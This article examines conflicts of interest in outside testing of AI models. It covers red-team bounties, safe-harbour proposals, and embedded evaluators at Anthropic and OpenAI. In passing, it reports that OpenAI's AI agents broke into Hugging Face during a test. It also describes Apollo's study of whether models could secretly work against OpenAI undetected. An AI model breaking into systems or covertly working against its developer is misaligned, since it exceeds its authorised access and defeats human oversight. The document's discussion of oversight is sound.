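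Both companies have an interest in how serious the break-in looks. Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the US government and had recently signed contracts with three federal agencies, so a dramatic result is good advertising. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed Cathedral's findings and called them serious, which suggests the flaw was real. His opinion doesn't settle whether Cathedral disclosed all its activity, which someone could check only by comparing its report with a complete log of what its agents did. A bounty programme could make such a log a condition of payment. Logs matter more now that agents do the testing, because a person may not know everything her agents opened.

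### Testing without permission

Developers could also learn from people they didn't choose. In 2024 more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter asking companies including OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and Midjourney for a legal and technical safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue people or close their accounts for testing a model in good faith. Researchers feared a ban or a lawsuit if they tested models without the company's permission, according to Mezha's Ukrainian summary of the letter, *Провідні дослідники штучного інтелекту вважають, що OpenAI, Meta та інші великі компанії*.

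The strongest reason for open testing is that outsiders don't depend on the developer for their next contract. Open testing also makes it riskier for a paid tester to hide a flaw, provided that thousands of other people may find it and can safely report it. But a researcher who expects a ban has a good reason to say nothing or to publish anonymously.

The usual reply is that some findings are dangerous in themselves. Ahmad and colleagues warn that revealing a little-known jailbreak can speed up misuse, and they recommend strict control over access and information. The warning is most convincing for biology, where a working jailbreak might help someone make a weapon before the developer can fix the model. A criminal who is caught could also claim to have been doing research.

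But this argument is mainly against publishing methods, and people can test a model without publishing how they broke it. A safe harbour could protect testers who report flaws privately and promptly, avoid accessing other people's data, and keep the details secret until the developer has had a fixed time to respond. After that, they could announce that the flaw exists without explaining how to use it. The Cathedral dispute suggests the two sides would still argue about whether a tester had met the conditions, so someone other than the developer should probably decide.

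### Testers who need the client's goodwill

An evaluator that wants only to please the developer can also have a split incentive. The developer needs to know the truth about its model, but the managers who decide whether to hire the evaluator again may prefer a reassuring report. If an unfavourable report has a 20% chance of losing the evaluator a $500,000 contract, reporting honestly costs the evaluator $100,000 on average.

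OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. That policy rules out paying for favorable results, but assessors may still hope for more work. Declining payment doesn't fully solve the problem either, as one investigation illustrates. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, to investigate. METR took no money for this, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

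The researchers still depended on OpenAI for access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that a planned two-day visit grew to six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. But they also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in had influenced their drafting and redaction decisions. This is unusually direct evidence that unpaid evaluators can also feel pressure to accommodate developers.

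In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had begun giving METR such access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can dispute these publicly without revealing what was redacted. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need its approval to publish.

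OpenAI named four embedded assessors on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols that include conflict-of-interest declarations and cooling-off periods. The table compares the assessors' terms with those of two evaluators at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
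| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | A narrow investigation | Anthropic's approval |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, on agreed terms | Redaction of confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; a list of approved employees | Redactions; OpenAI must confirm anything known only from employees |
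| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models and documents | No results about models that stay internal |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | "Deep access", not defined further | Will publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Most of these limits have a plausible reason, but together they give OpenAI a lot of control. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety test. Under the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Apollo can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. If the employee isn't on the approved list, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her, according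 to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

That rule is likely to discourage employees from coming forward, particularly since OpenAI had dismissed three employees a few weeks earlier for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He thinks the company is quietly abandoning its promise of employee-like access.

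Others share his view. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the assessors' teams, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Mowshowitz is glad the assessments are happening but notes that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI answers that there are no standards yet for this work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

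Developers have reason to worry about leaks. Evaluators often work for several competitors, and Reuters' sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded staff would carry secrets to a rival. One measure under discussion would bar anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Evaluators are also targets for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, but METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. These risks are good reasons to redact technical secrets, but not to let developers choose which questions evaluators ask.

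An evaluator may also have other business with the developer that pays it. Anthropic is paying Accenture, whose AI arm, Faculty, was Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the fee, but it has a wider partnership to protect. In an open letter, evaluators argue that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

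Anthropic says a shared fund or governments should pay evaluators in the long run. Shared funding would remove the fear of losing a fee, but METR's experience with the Hugging Face report suggests evaluators would still worry about losing access. The law offers little help so far. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it. California went further in September 2026 with two laws, one creating a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state register of AI auditors. A register could help exclude evaluators with obvious conflicts, but if developers can still choose anyone on it, evaluators will have to compete for their approval.
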